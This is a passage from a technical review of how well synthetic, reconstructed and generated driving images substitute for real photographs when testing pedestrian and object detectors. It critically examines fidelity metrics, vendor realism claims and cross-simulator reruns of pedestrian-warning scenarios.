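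They counted an inconsistent detection whenever a detector found a safety-relevant object in only one image of a pair. They also tried to reduce the number of inconsistencies with a simple filter that adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images. Each setting could take five values from 0.8 to 1.2, which gives 125 combinations. The table shows the number of inconsistent detections over all 90 pairs for the best and worst combinations.

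| Detector | CARLA style | ControlNet, outlines | ControlNet, depth map |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 to 123 | 216 to 231 | 230 to 240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 to 244 | 475 to 512 | 592 to 610 |
| SSD300 | 105 to 130 | 107 to 117 | 240 to 256 |

The choice of generator matters much more than the choice of filter. The best filter combination had 3 to 19 per cent fewer inconsistencies than the worst, whereas copies generated from depth maps had 2.2 to 2.8 times as many as copies in the CARLA style, even with the best filter for each. This may be partly because style transfer alters an existing photograph, while ControlNet generates everything except the outlines or distances. The CARLA-style set is therefore probably less synthetic than a scene rendered from scratch in CARLA, and its good result doesn't show that CARLA itself is a faithful simulator.

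The gain from tuning is also smaller than it first appears. It compares the best filter with the worst, but a developer would want to know how much the best filter improves on using none. The published counts also come from the same 90 images that Cheng and colleagues used to choose the filters. Among 125 combinations, some will do well partly by luck, and only testing on new images could show how much of the gain remains. In eight of the nine cases, the best combination used the lowest sharpness tested, so a wider search might have found a better one.

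The best filter differed between detectors. In six of the nine cases it also depended on whether the aim was safety-aware or output-value fidelity, though three of those differences were a single step in one setting. Cheng and colleagues take this as support for defining fidelity relative to the model and the purpose. If they are right, a developer who retrains the detector has to recheck the generator, because a filter that suited the old network may not suit the new one.

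The counts cannot show which detector the synthetic images suit best, because they do not account for how many objects each detector finds. Objects that a detector misses in both images count as consistent, so a detector that never found anything would have no inconsistencies. This could explain the low counts for SSD300, which was by far the weakest detector in Smajić's tests for KI Absicherung.

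### The miss that a synthetic image hides

A detection error that occurs only in the synthetic image wastes some engineering time, but one that occurs only in the real image is a failure that the synthetic test hides. In one of the KITTI photographs, a detector found four of six nearby cars and missed two on the left. In the synthetic copy, it found those two but missed another car that it had found in the photograph. A developer who tested only on the copy would have investigated that one miss and recorded the two real failures as successes.

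Cheng and colleagues distinguish hidden failures from false leads but add them together when they choose a filter. Suppose one filter leaves 10 hidden failures and 90 false leads, while another leaves 60 hidden failures and 30 false leads. The search would select the second because its total is 90 instead of 100, although it hides six times as many real failures. A safety engineer would give hidden failures more weight, or set a limit on them and minimise false leads within that limit.

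The definition of safety-aware fidelity is less strict than the test used in the experiment. In the experiment, each copy had to match the photograph it came from, but the definition requires only that *some* real image with the same description gives the same result. Suppose a detector misses women in dark coats at dusk in 90 per cent of real photographs but in none of the synthetic images. Every synthetic image still satisfies the definition, because the detector finds the woman in some of the real photographs too.

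This undermines one of the paper's stated aims, that a synthetic test revealing no safety problems should give a strong guarantee about real behaviour. The definition fits the claim about finding failures much better. If the detector misses a pedestrian in a faithful synthetic image, it also misses one in at least one real image of the same description. But the tester can establish this only by finding such an image, and may have none for the rare scenes that motivate synthetic testing.

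Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is one-sided and say they kept it that way for simplicity. They also point out that using a limited set of recordings is cautious, because a tester with fewer real images may miss a match that exists but cannot find one that doesn't. This is correct, but it protects only against wrongly calling an image faithful under the definition and does not address the problem of the dark coats.

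A fourth set of synthetic images shows how the definition could become stronger. ChatGPT described KITTI photographs, and the image generator DALL-E 3 drew new scenes from the descriptions. The researchers could not control the number or position of vehicles, so comparing individual objects no longer made sense. Instead they compared the share of nearby objects that the detector missed in each kind of image. Such a comparison would expose the problem with the dark coats, but it needs enough real photographs for every description to estimate a miss rate.

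Deciding which objects matter for safety is also difficult. Cheng and colleagues treated objects below a certain area in the image as too far away to be dangerous, which they call an oversimplified substitute for a proper safety analysis. A child one metre tall and 30 centimetres wide, 25 metres from the camera, fills less than half the area of a car's rear at 50 metres. A threshold that removes distant cars could therefore remove a child whom the driver urgently needs to see. Grouping pedestrians by braking distance, as Feifel and colleagues proposed for pedestrian benchmarks, would avoid this mistake if the dataset records distances. The published counts also do not list pedestrians separately, so readers cannot tell how consistent the detectors were on people.

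### The right output for the wrong reason

A model may give the same answer on a real image and its synthetic counterpart for different reasons. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that steers 20 degrees to the left in both versions of a scene, because of a pedestrian in the real image and a traffic sign in the synthetic one. Output-value fidelity would be perfect, but the synthetic image would not have tested the car's response to the pedestrian. Comparing the model's intermediate layers would not reliably reveal the difference, because those layers also contain many features that don't affect the decision.

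They therefore proposed *decisive feature fidelity* (DFF), which compares only the parts of each image that determine the model's output. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) translates the result into classes of objects, such as road or sky (the C stands for "concept"). Both methods measure whether the model reaches its output from the same evidence in both images, a property called mechanism parity.

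C-DFF starts with a photograph $x_r$, its synthetic counterpart $x_s$ and a model that stays unchanged throughout. For each image $x$ separately, a search program looks for a small alteration that would shift the model's output. It does this by finding an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\big(s(x')-s_{\text{target}}\big)^2 + w\cdot\text{mean}\,|x'-x| + \lambda\cdot\text{TV}(x')$$

$s(x')$ is a single number that summarises the output, such as the steering value. The first term pulls this number towards a target, and the second penalises large alterations. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the third term penalises scattered specks. The weights $w$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms. After 60 or 80 rounds, the program records how much it has altered each pixel. This record is called the decisive map, because the output presumably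 depends most on the pixels that the program altered most.

A segmentation model then assigns every pixel to one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, and the program reduces both the decisive map and the class labels to a grid of 16 by 16 cells. The importance $c_k$ of class $k$ is the average alteration in the cells that belong to it. C-DFF is the mean squared difference between the two sets of importances:

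$$\text{C-DFF} = \frac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19}\big(c_k(x_r)-c_k(x_s)\big)^2$$

Suppose the road's importance falls from 0.03 in the photograph to 0.02 in the synthetic image, the sky's rises from 0.005 to 0.015, and the other 17 classes stay the same. C-DFF is then $(0.01^2+0.01^2)/19$, or about 0.00001. Besides this overall change, a developer can see from the differences for each class that the model relies less on the road and more on the sky, and could then look for a fault in how the simulator draws skies.

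### Three driving models on KITTI and its rendered copy

Safaei and colleagues applied C-DFF to 2,126 pairs of frames from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. They tested a network that predicts a steering angle and two parts of YOLOP, a network for driving scenes. One part marks the drivable area and the other marks the lane lines. None of the three detects pedestrians, so the study demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how well rendered people substitute for real ones.

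In the rendered images, open ground, walls and sky were on average more important for steering, and traffic signs, trucks and buildings were less important. Cars, poles and walls were more important for the drivable area, and buildings were less important. For the classes that changed most, average importance shifted by between 0.002 and 0.01. These are averages over many frames and do not show that any particular output was wrong.

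The steering results are shaky because most steering runs missed their target. The program is meant to bring the output within 0.08 of the target, but in a sample of 50 runs on rendered images, the median final distance was 0.40 for steering, compared with less than 0.01 for the two YOLOP models. The decisive map from a failed run records an unsuccessful alteration, so it may not mark what the steering angle depends on.

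The pass rates also need careful interpretation. For each model, the team set a threshold that 90 per cent of the pairs in three of the recorded scenes would meet, then applied it to two further scenes. For the drivable area, 97 per cent of the new pairs passed. For steering and lane lines, the published percentiles imply a pass rate slightly below 90 per cent. A pass means that the evidence differs no more than it usually does between KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, but the difference may still be large, because the threshold comes from the same rendered copy whose fidelity is in question. Comparing two photographs of the same scene would give a better standard. In 2025, Safaei and colleagues had mentioned pairs of real images as one possible source of thresholds.

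### Does agreement in output imply agreement in evidence?

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) combines DFF and C-DFF in a longer study of the same three models. This time the synthetic images came from ten versions of ControlNet that the team trained to imitate Virtual KITTI 2. The main test used 96 photographs from three scenes, each with ten generated counterparts. The team also improved the search, which now targets a shift of 0.1 from the model's original output and, where possible, keeps the smallest alteration that produces at least 80 per cent of that shift.

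Output agreement was a poor sign of mechanism parity. If pairs with similar outputs also had similar decisive maps, the rank correlation between output agreement and the distance between the maps would be strongly negative. It was −0.14 for the drivable area, −0.09 for lane lines and +0.22 for steering, where pairs with better output agreement tended to have slightly less similar maps. On 60 pairs from two other scenes, all three correlations were close to zero. Similarity in appearance and in the model's intermediate layers was also a poor guide to the decisive maps in most cases.

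The team counted 426 cases, out of 2,880 combinations of model, generator and photograph (14.8 per cent), in which an image seemed faithful by its appearance and the model's output but the evidence had moved. That is only slightly more than the 13.5 per cent expected by chance if seeming faithful were unrelated to whether the evidence moved. Images were judged to seem faithful relative to the other generated images, so their outputs could still match poorly. One illustrated example, for lane lines, has an output agreement of just 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is above this model's average of 0.12. Many of the generated images would fail a reasonable test of output-value fidelity alone.

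A weak correlation could also arise because the decisive maps were mostly noise. To rule this out, the team added a small patch to the images and used its brightness to encode the correct steering angle. It trained one copy of the steering network to rely on the patch and another to ignore it and use the road. The team then set the patch to encode the original network's prediction, so that both copies agreed equally well with the original. The decisive maps still differed between the copies. The share of the alteration that fell on the patch was 3.5 times what chance would produce for the copy that relied on it, and 0.7 times for the other.

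This is good evidence that the method can detect a large change in the pixels a steering network relies on. It is less clear that it can measure the smaller changes between photographs and synthetic images. The team repeated the calculation with a simpler way of finding the decisive pixels. The two ways ranked the pairs similarly for the drivable area (correlation 0.87) but hardly agreed for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). An attempt to plant a similar clue in the YOLOP models failed. The team therefore recommends the method for screening large sets of images and not for scoring individual generators.

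The shifts in class importance need similar caution. Poles and open ground lost importance on average with the generated images, but with the original renderings, poles had gained importance for both YOLOP models and open ground had gained importance for steering. Both the images and the search changed between the two studies, so neither set of shifts shows what simulators get wrong in general.

### Tuning a generator to preserve the evidence

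A measure of mechanism parity could also serve as a target for improving the generator. Safaei and colleagues reported some success with this in 2025. They trained a small network to choose an image generator's settings for each scene, including contrast, brightness and blur, so that the decisive maps for synthetic and real images became more alike. On 425 held-out pairs, the maps and pixels matched better than before, and agreement between the outputs stayed about the same.

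The larger study did not reproduce this improvement. Nine of its ten generators were also trained to preserve the model's output, its decisive map or the importance of each class, but none preserved the evidence significantly better than the plain generator. The team had retrained the whole generator instead of adjusting its settings and had also selected pairs more strictly, so it could not tell which change was responsible for the different result. With 96 pairs, the study could also have missed a modest improvement.

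All three generators that the team had tuned to the steering network produced visibly broken pictures. Yet one of them had the highest output agreement of the ten generators for both the drivable area and lane lines, so a developer who selected by output agreement alone might have chosen it. The same kind of mistake in a pedestrian test would be to choose a generator because the detector finds as many people in its pictures as in the photographs, even though the pictures no longer show recognisable people.

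### Applying the method to pedestrians

To use C-DFF for pedestrian detection, a tester would have to summarize the output separately for each person, for example by the detector's confidence that she is there. The grid would also have to be finer. In a KITTI image, which is about 1,248 pixels wide, each of the 16 columns covers 78 pixels, and each cell takes the label of a single pixel. A pedestrian 30 pixels wide can therefore disappear from the class map. With these changes, the method could help explain why a detector finds a rendered woman but misses a real one. For example, the detector might rely on an unnaturally sharp outline around the rendered woman's coat, which would fit the importance of outlines in Smajić's tests.

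The method still needs a photograph for comparison, and a simulated emergency usually has none. If a tester adds a child running into the road to a simulated copy of a photographed street, the evidence should differ from that in the original photograph. For such cases, Safaei and colleagues suggest checking whether the evidence stays stable under small controlled changes or stays within an acceptable range. The range is hard to choose. If it is based on ordinary traffic, the check may raise an alarm because the model has reacted to the child.

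## Scenes reconstructed or generated from real recordings

Comparing a detector's behaviour on real and synthetic images requires a photograph and a synthetic image of the same scene. Developers already have the photograph if they build the synthetic scene from a recorded drive, as they do for much of the newer test data. An unaltered copy adds little to the recording. It becomes useful when a tester moves the camera or adds a pedestrian, but the photograph then no longer shows the same scene.

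### From a drive to an editable street

Neural reconstruction builds a 3D model of the street from a drive's camera images, often together with lidar data. The software starts with a rough model, renders it from each position where the camera took an image, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the render and the image. After many rounds, it can also render views from positions the camera never occupied. A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores the scene in a neural network that gives the colour and density of each point in space. 3D Gaussian splatting stores the scene as many soft, coloured blobs and is faster to render.

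Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction*, give the usual formula for the colour of a pixel in Gaussian splatting:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

The blobs are numbered from front to back, $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. Suppose a woman in a dark coat (brightness 0.1) stands in front of a pale wall (0.8), and the blobs in her coat have a combined opacity of only 0.6. The wall shows through her, so the pixel's brightness is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. Her contrast with the wall falls from 0.7 to 0.42, and a detector that would find her in the photograph may miss her in the render.

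Reconstruction removes much of the difference between simulated and real scenes that comes from a simulator's limited library of objects. The buildings, road surface and parked cars come from a real street and keep their real arrangement and the colours the camera recorded. Che and colleagues store the background and each moving object separately, so a tester can delete, move or insert cars.

Reconstruction also introduces errors. The program fits the model only to images from the recorded path, so holes and floating specks can appear when the virtual car moves three metres to the side. The stored colours also include the lighting at the time of recording. If a tester copies a man from a sunny pavement into the shadow of a building, he stays sunlit and casts no shadow unless the software relights him. People are harder to reconstruct than cars because they change shape as they walk, and some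 methods treat every moving object as rigid.

### Generated driving video

Generative driving models learn from recorded driving and produce video without a fixed 3D scene. They create new frames from a text prompt, a layout of roads and boxes, or past frames combined with the car's next movement. Generating from a layout extends the label-to-image synthesis of the Cityscapes experiments. Generating from past frames and the next movement lets the video respond to the driving software. If the car brakes, the junction ahead approaches more slowly.

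A generative model can produce clothes, weather and streets that no simulator library contains, and it leaves no holes in the scene. But, as with images redrawn from label maps, the image may not match its label, so the test can count a correct detection as an error. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists artefacts and hallucinations among the remaining problems of neural and generative rendering. When each frame builds on earlier generated ones, errors can persist, so a pedestrian who disappears in one frame may be missing from all later frames.

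Some developers combine reconstruction with generation. Che and colleagues render a reconstructed street from a displaced viewpoint, use a diffusion model to repair the image, and transfer the repairs to the 3D scene. This fills many of the holes in the reconstruction with invented content. In a test where a child steps out from behind a parked van, the side of the van that no camera recorded is partly invented, which may affect whether the child's feet are visible under the van before she steps out.

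### Real-trained detectors on reconstructed streets

Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) made an early large comparison of real and rendered driving images in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* They reconstructed 111 scenes from nuScenes, a set of street recordings, with a NeRF method called NeuRAD. All were daylight scenes without rain, because no neural rendering method for driving data could handle lens flare or water spray. The researchers withheld some frames from the reconstruction and rendered the same views. They then took three detectors trained on real images and ran them on both the renders and the withheld frames.

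They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP). For each class of object, average precision summarises the share of detections that are correct as the detector finds more of the objects, and mAP is the average over the classes. They also calculated detection agreement by treating the detections on the photographs as the truth for those on the renders, then the reverse, and averaging the two scores. The table gives both mAP and detection agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.

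| Detector | mAP, photographs | mAP, renders | Relative loss | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |

Missed and spurious objects caused most of the loss. When a detector found an object, its estimates of position and size were less affected. PETR and BEVFormer scored practically the same on the photographs but almost nine points apart on the renders, so a developer who compared them only on the renders would have wrongly concluded that one was clearly better. The scores average over all object classes, so the loss for pedestrians is unknown. It could well be larger than for cars, since NeuRAD treats every moving object as rigid.

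These were the easiest views, because each lay between frames the program had used. Lindström and colleagues also moved the virtual camera one and two metres sideways in 14 scenes where the shift would not put it inside another car or a building. They had already fine-tuned the detectors on images with artificial NeRF artefacts to make them more tolerant of renders. Even so, agreement fell from 77 without a shift to 60 at two metres for BEVFormer, from 71 to 54 for PETR, and from 62 to 40 for FCOS3D.

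There were no photographs from the shifted positions, so the researchers compared the shifted renders with detections from the original position. Even a perfect renderer would not reach full agreement, because a pedestrian visible from one lane may be hidden behind a lamp post from the next. The detector may also be unused to the new view. Lindström and colleagues found signs of this in a network that maps road edges and lane markings. When they turned the cameras by 90 degrees, the network's mAP was only 5.2, although it had already trained on NeRF images. Training on rotated views raised its mAP to 17.3. Much of the low score therefore came from the network's inexperience with such views, but the researchers stress that they could not fully separate this from the effect of poor image quality.

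Fine-tuning the detectors on renders also narrows the gap between their scores on renders and on photographs. It raised FCOS3D's score on unshifted renders from 13.5 to 23.5, while its score on photographs fell slightly, from 32.2 to 31.2. PETR gained nine points on renders and lost 3.5 on photographs. A carmaker that used this method would have to install the fine-tuned detector in its cars, because the test results would apply only to that version.

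For shifted views, which have no matching real images, Lindström and colleagues suggest using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID measures how much two sets of images differ in the features that a pretrained network extracts, and it doesn't require matching pairs. In their data, detection agreement was higher when FID was lower. They showed this for one renderer and one detector. Other similarity scores have given unstable results across datasets, which is a reason to check the relationship again for each new combination of renderer and detector.

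Che and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck company Waabi and the University of Toronto, compared rendered views from a displaced camera position with real photographs. They used PandaSet, a dataset recorded by a car with six cameras. They reconstructed each scene from the front camera alone, rendered what the front-left camera should have seen, and ran a ready-made detector on both the render and that camera's photograph. Recall was 0.61 with their method and 0.38 with plain Gaussian splatting. A recall of 0.61 apparently means that the detector found in the render about 61 per cent of the objects it had found in the photograph.

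This is better evidence than a similarity score, but both cameras sit on the same car, whereas a lane change moves the whole car several metres. For sideways shifts, Che and colleagues report only FID, which rose from 61 at one metre to 114 at five metres, compared with a rise from 83 to 232 for plain Gaussian splatting. They show pictures of scenes with inserted, moved and deleted vehicles but report no detection results for them.

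### Korean streets in a digital twin

Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, tested whether detectors trained on real images respond to frames a diffusion model generated from a simulated copy of the street as they do to real ones. The simulator came from MORAI, a Korean company where Jeon works and two other researchers worked during the study. It contains a digital twin (a detailed virtual copy) of two urban districts, with their actual road network, terrain and buildings.

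The researchers first used satellite positions to locate each recorded drive in the twin. They replaced every recorded car, bus and truck with a model from the simulator's library, choosing the most similar-looking of the five closest in size. They estimated where the sensors had sat on the recording car so that the virtual cameras would have the same view. Finally, a diffusion model turned the simulator's picture, depth map and class labels into a realistic frame. They had trained it on 134 recorded clips and their simulated copies. The test used 34 other clips from the same districts, with about 6,000 frames.

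Lim and colleagues then tested three detectors, trained on real images from these districts, on the photographs, the raw simulator images and the generated frames. The percentages give each detector's score on the simulator images or generated frames as a share of its score on the photographs.

| Detector | mAP, photographs | mAP, simulator pictures | mAP, generated frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 (47.5%) | 32.0 (61.3%) |
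| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 (57.6%) | 37.0 (69.2%) |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 (51.4%) | 35.5 (58.7%) |

The diffusion model helped every detector, but each still lost 31 to 41 per cent of its score. PETR scored seven points higher than DETR3D on the photographs but 1.5 points lower on the generated frames, so a company using the generated frames to choose between them would have picked the weaker one.

Some of the loss comes from the scoring rather than the look of the images. Lim and colleagues scored every detection against the labels of the original recording, but the library vehicles differ slightly in position from the real ones, and also differ in size. The corners of the simulated boxes were on average 0.57 metres from those of the real boxes. If a generated frame shows a car half a metre too far to the left and the detector correctly reports it there, the score may still fall. Scoring the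 same detections against the simulator's own boxes would have helped to separate the two causes.

Appearance may not be the main remaining obstacle. The diffusion model made the images much more realistic as measured by FID, which fell from 101 to 13, but the share of its score that PETR kept rose only from 51 to 59 per cent. The remaining loss could come from misplaced vehicles or from details that FID does not capture.

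Like the rendered traffic signs, the generated frames worked much better as training data than as test data. An FCOS3D trained only on generated frames reached 90 per cent of the mAP of one trained on photographs of the same scenes, with both tested on real images. The FCOS3D trained on photographs kept only 61 per cent of its score when tested on generated frames.

Lim and colleagues rebuilt only cars, buses and trucks, so their study contains no pedestrians. They also edited one ordinary clip to make a car overtake and stop, and generated images of the new scene. They present these images as an exploratory step towards producing dangerous situations and did not run a detector on them, so the study has no measurement for an edited scene.

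Labels can also distort a comparison even when every object is in the right place. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Hemion, Hengsbach and colleagues, 2024), the simulation company dSPACE's final report on its part in the German project KI Data Tooling, compares KITTI with its rendered copy, Virtual KITTI. The copy has labels for many barely recognisable cars that KITTI's annotators left unmarked. In four of the six scenes, a detector scored higher on the synthetic images than on the real ones. When the team kept only the boxes present in both datasets, the scores in those scenes moved closer together.

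Hemion and colleagues conclude that in some scenes the synthetic images are good enough for the network to recognise and miss the same objects as in the real ones. Similar average scores do not establish this, because a detector can score the same on two sets of images while missing different cars in each.

### Parallel Domain's ten per cent

Parallel Domain sells PD Replica Sim, which places virtual road users in digital twins of real locations. Its *Protecting our Most Vulnerable* (2025) reports that, in the company's own tests, pedestrian detectors performed within 10 per cent of their real-world level on the simulator's images, and calls the simulator "a reliable proxy for real-world testing".

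The real set contains 245 frames chosen from 26 residential scenes in the Waymo Open Dataset. The synthetic set contains 30 frames generated from eight locations, with the nearest pedestrian 15 to 30 metres away and no other traffic. The two sets show different streets and people. The three detectors, Dino, GLIP and YOLOv8, were off-the-shelf models with no special training for driving.

Parallel Domain compared each detector's results on real and synthetic data using three scores: mAP; the area under part of the precision-recall curve; and the F1 score, which balances precision and recall at a given confidence. It then averaged the absolute differences between the real and synthetic scores. For Dino, the differences were 0.098, 0.121 and 0.081, averaging 0.10. The average was 0.07 for GLIP and about 0.02 for YOLOv8, though the company gives the YOLOv8 figure as 3 per cent in one place and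 2 per cent in another.

The "10 per cent" is therefore a difference of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. If Dino's mAP on real data were 0.40, a difference of 0.098 would be about a quarter of it. The company's summary also gives the differences in mAP as 1 to 3 per cent, which does not fit the 0.098 it reports for Dino. The 10 per cent is the largest difference among the three detectors tested, so a fourth could exceed it.

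Absolute differences don't show whether the detectors scored higher on the synthetic or the real images, which is what a safety engineer most needs to know. Parallel Domain mentions that recall tended to be higher on its synthetic images, probably because small visual artefacts led the detectors to propose more boxes. A miss rate measured on these images would therefore tend to be too low.

The average also doesn't show which people a detector missed. Suppose the detector misses 10 of 100 people in the real images, all wearing dark coats, and 10 of 100 in the synthetic images, all partly hidden by a hedge. Recall is the same in both sets, but a developer who studied the synthetic misses would try to fix the wrong weakness.

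Parallel Domain acknowledges that the two sets do not match exactly and attributes part of the measured gap to this. The differences in content could have made the gap larger or smaller. For example, an empty residential street may be easier than a busy one and so hide a loss caused by the rendering. Without matching pairs, the result cannot isolate the effect of the simulator, however small the gap. Parallel Domain says it is working on a comparison of such pairs. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation, notes that perception gaps also appear between two real datasets whose cars carry different sensors.

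The test supports only the conclusion that three general-purpose detectors had broadly similar average scores on roughly similar residential scenes. It does not support a miss rate for a particular braking system. The company did not compare any edited version of a recorded scene with reality, so the test also does not show how detectors respond to edited scenes.

### Measuring the drive instead of the detection

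Waabi pairs real drives with recreations in its simulator, Waabi World, and compares how the truck drives in each by measuring how far its paths differ. The company claims an "average realism score of 99.7%" for the simulator. That score is based on Waabi's own metric, according to the University of Toronto's *Waabi develops realism metric to gauge reliability of autonomous vehicle simulators*.

Requiring the simulated drive to follow a similar path to the real one is sensible, because the path reflects the combined effect of the sensors, software and vehicle. But similar paths can hide differences in detection. For example, a truck's detector might find a man on the hard shoulder in the real drive but miss him in the simulator. If the truck stays in its lane both times, the paths match perfectly and the score records no difference. If the man had stepped onto the road, the missed detection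 could have affected whether the truck braked.

An average near 100 is also consistent with rare failures. If each scenario is scored from 0 to 100, then 997 perfect matches and three complete failures average 99.7. How much the average means depends on which scenarios Waabi chose and how the worst of them turned out.

Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's founder, told Tech Brew (2025) that agreement across very many situations that reflect reality basically proves "there's no difference between the real world and simulation". The argument is reasonable for situations like those in the sample. It is much weaker for a near-collision that no truck has driven through, and testing such situations is a major reason to have a simulator.

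Waabi also inserts virtual road users into the live sensor data of a real truck on a test track. Waabi says in *mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of av safety* that the truck responds to them as if they were physically there. The road, the weather and the truck's movements are real, which removes several sources of error. But the inserted pedestrian is still synthetic, and a matching path on drives without inserted road users is not evidence that the detector reacts to an inserted pedestrian as it would to a real one.

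*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) makes a different comparison. It presents a generative model that produces the camera view while a driving program steers, and compares it with NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction-based simulator. The driving program, traffic and starting conditions were kept the same, so any systematic difference in driving would come from the images. This shows how much the choice of simulator matters, but both sets of images are synthetic, so the results could agree with each other and still differ from driving on real roads.

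*Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilt a recorded urban drive in CARLA to compare a driving model's behavior in simulation and in reality. The model behaved more as it had on the real drive when the camera view was rendered with Gaussian splatting than when it was given CARLA's ordinary images. The study tested only one urban scenario and does not show that the remaining difference is small enough for a safety test.

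### When the scene has changed

Using an edited scene as safety evidence relies on two assumptions. The first is that the detector behaves similarly on a recording and its unedited reconstruction, which testers can measure. The second is that the detector behaves similarly on the edited scene and a real recording of the same scene. Evidence for the first gives only limited support to the second, because editing can add errors that the original reconstruction did not contain.

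Suppose a tester inserts a girl between two parked cars in a recorded scene. Her outline may be sharper than the rest of the picture, and she may lack a shadow. A detector could find her because of these flaws but miss a real girl in the same place, or it could miss her because of them. The tester has no photograph of a real girl there to compare, so a hit or a miss doesn't show which error is present. Even matching outputs on the real and simulated versions of the unedited scene would not rule out these errors, since *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* found that similar outputs are weak evidence about which parts of an image a model relied on. Statistical corrections based on pairs of real and simulated images have the same problem, because the edited scene has no real counterpart.

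Some edits can be checked against existing recordings. A tester could replace a pedestrian in the reconstruction with a figure from the library, in the same place and pose, and compare the result with the original photograph. Running the detector on hundreds of such pairs would show whether it finds inserted figures more or less often than real people. If the edit moves the camera, a second drive in the neighbouring lane could supply the photographs for comparison, although the traffic would have changed.

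These checks need to cover many different streets as well as many frames. In KI Data Tooling, the project partner Bosch found that image similarity and detection scores tended to vary less within a scene than between scenes. A thousand successful insertions on one sunny avenue would therefore be weak evidence that insertion works on a narrow street in the rain.

They would also cover mostly ordinary situations, because the recordings contain mostly those. Replacing a woman waiting at a crossing with a synthetic figure tests the lighting and the outline, but not the blurred image of a child who runs out three metres ahead of the car. Someone would have to stage that scene with a dummy on a closed road to get a real image to compare with it.

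## Repeating simulated pedestrian tests in a second simulator and on a track

The most direct way to check a simulated failure is to rerun the scenario in a second simulator, which is cheaper, or with a real car on a closed road, which is more convincing. Two research groups published such checks for pedestrian scenarios in 2020. Both tested whole driving functions in motion instead of a detector on stored images, so a result could change because the software perceived the pedestrian differently or because the car and the pedestrian no longer met at the same place and time.

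### A search for dangerous crossings

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues took a search for dangerous scenarios that Ben Abdessalem had developed in Siemens' PreScan simulator and repeated it in Pro-SiVIC, the simulator SMIRK runs in. They tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers of pedestrians. PeVi monitors a rectangle in front of the car and sizes it according to the car's speed and the shape of the road. When a sensor reports an object in the rectangle or within 20 centimetres of it, and the time to collision is short enough, a vision component checks whether the object is a pedestrian. If it is, PeVi warns the driver but does not brake, so a collision in these tests does not mean that PeVi failed.

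In every scenario, the car drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses from the right. Five numbers vary: the car's speed (up to 25 metres per second), the pedestrian's speed and direction, and her starting position along and across the road. A genetic algorithm called NSGA-II simulates ten scenarios, combines the numbers of the most promising ones, shifts some at random and simulates the results. It looks for small values of the shortest distance between car and pedestrian, the shortest distance between pedestrian and warning rectangle, and the shortest time to collision. None of these measures depends on whether PeVi detects the pedestrian, so the search finds missed pedestrians only among the dangerous encounters it looks for.

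Each search ran for 150 minutes and returned ten scenarios. The team ran 40 searches in each simulator, giving 400 scenarios per simulator. It called a scenario critical if the car hit the pedestrian, came within a metre of her or had at most half a second left before a collision. It classed a critical scenario as unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian, and as safe otherwise.

All 800 scenarios were critical, and PeVi missed the pedestrian in 229 of those from PreScan and 236 of those from Pro-SiVIC. The totals are close, but the two sets contain different scenarios and suggest different weaknesses. In PreScan, 181 of the 229 misses occurred when the car was going faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, most misses depended on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only consistent finding was that PeVi missed every pedestrian when the car was going 72 km/h or faster.

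### Exchanging the scenarios

The team then ran each simulator's 400 scenarios in the other one. To make the scenes match, it had built a bare road in both, with no buildings or pedestrian shadow, and converted the positions, angles and speeds. The pedestrian was still a man in PreScan and a woman in Pro-SiVIC, with different clothes and a different running style, and only Pro-SiVIC had mountains on the horizon. PeVi also lost about a fifth of the messages that Pro-SiVIC sent, so the team ran each scenario in Pro-SiVIC 20 times and used the most frequent values.

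| Scenarios from | Original verdict | Number | Unsafe in the other simulator | Critical, but pedestrian detected | No longer critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | unsafe | 229 | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| PreScan | safe | 171 | 38 | 114 | 19 |
| Pro-SiVIC | unsafe | 236 | 212 | 0 | 24 |
| Pro-SiVIC | safe | 164 | 0 | 64 | 100 |

When PreScan scenarios were repeated in Pro-SiVIC, only 34 per cent of the unsafe ones stayed unsafe, and 22 per cent of the safe ones became unsafe. A failure in PreScan was therefore a weak sign of a failure in Pro-SiVIC. When Pro-SiVIC scenarios were repeated in PreScan, 90 per cent of the unsafe ones stayed unsafe and none of the safe ones became unsafe.

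Most of the PreScan failures that disappeared did so because of differences in movement. Of the 151 scenarios that were no longer unsafe, 106 were no longer critical. Nearly all PreScan scenarios had ended in a collision, so the pedestrian in these 106 must usually have passed more than a metre from the car. The other 45 were still critical, but PeVi detected the pedestrian.

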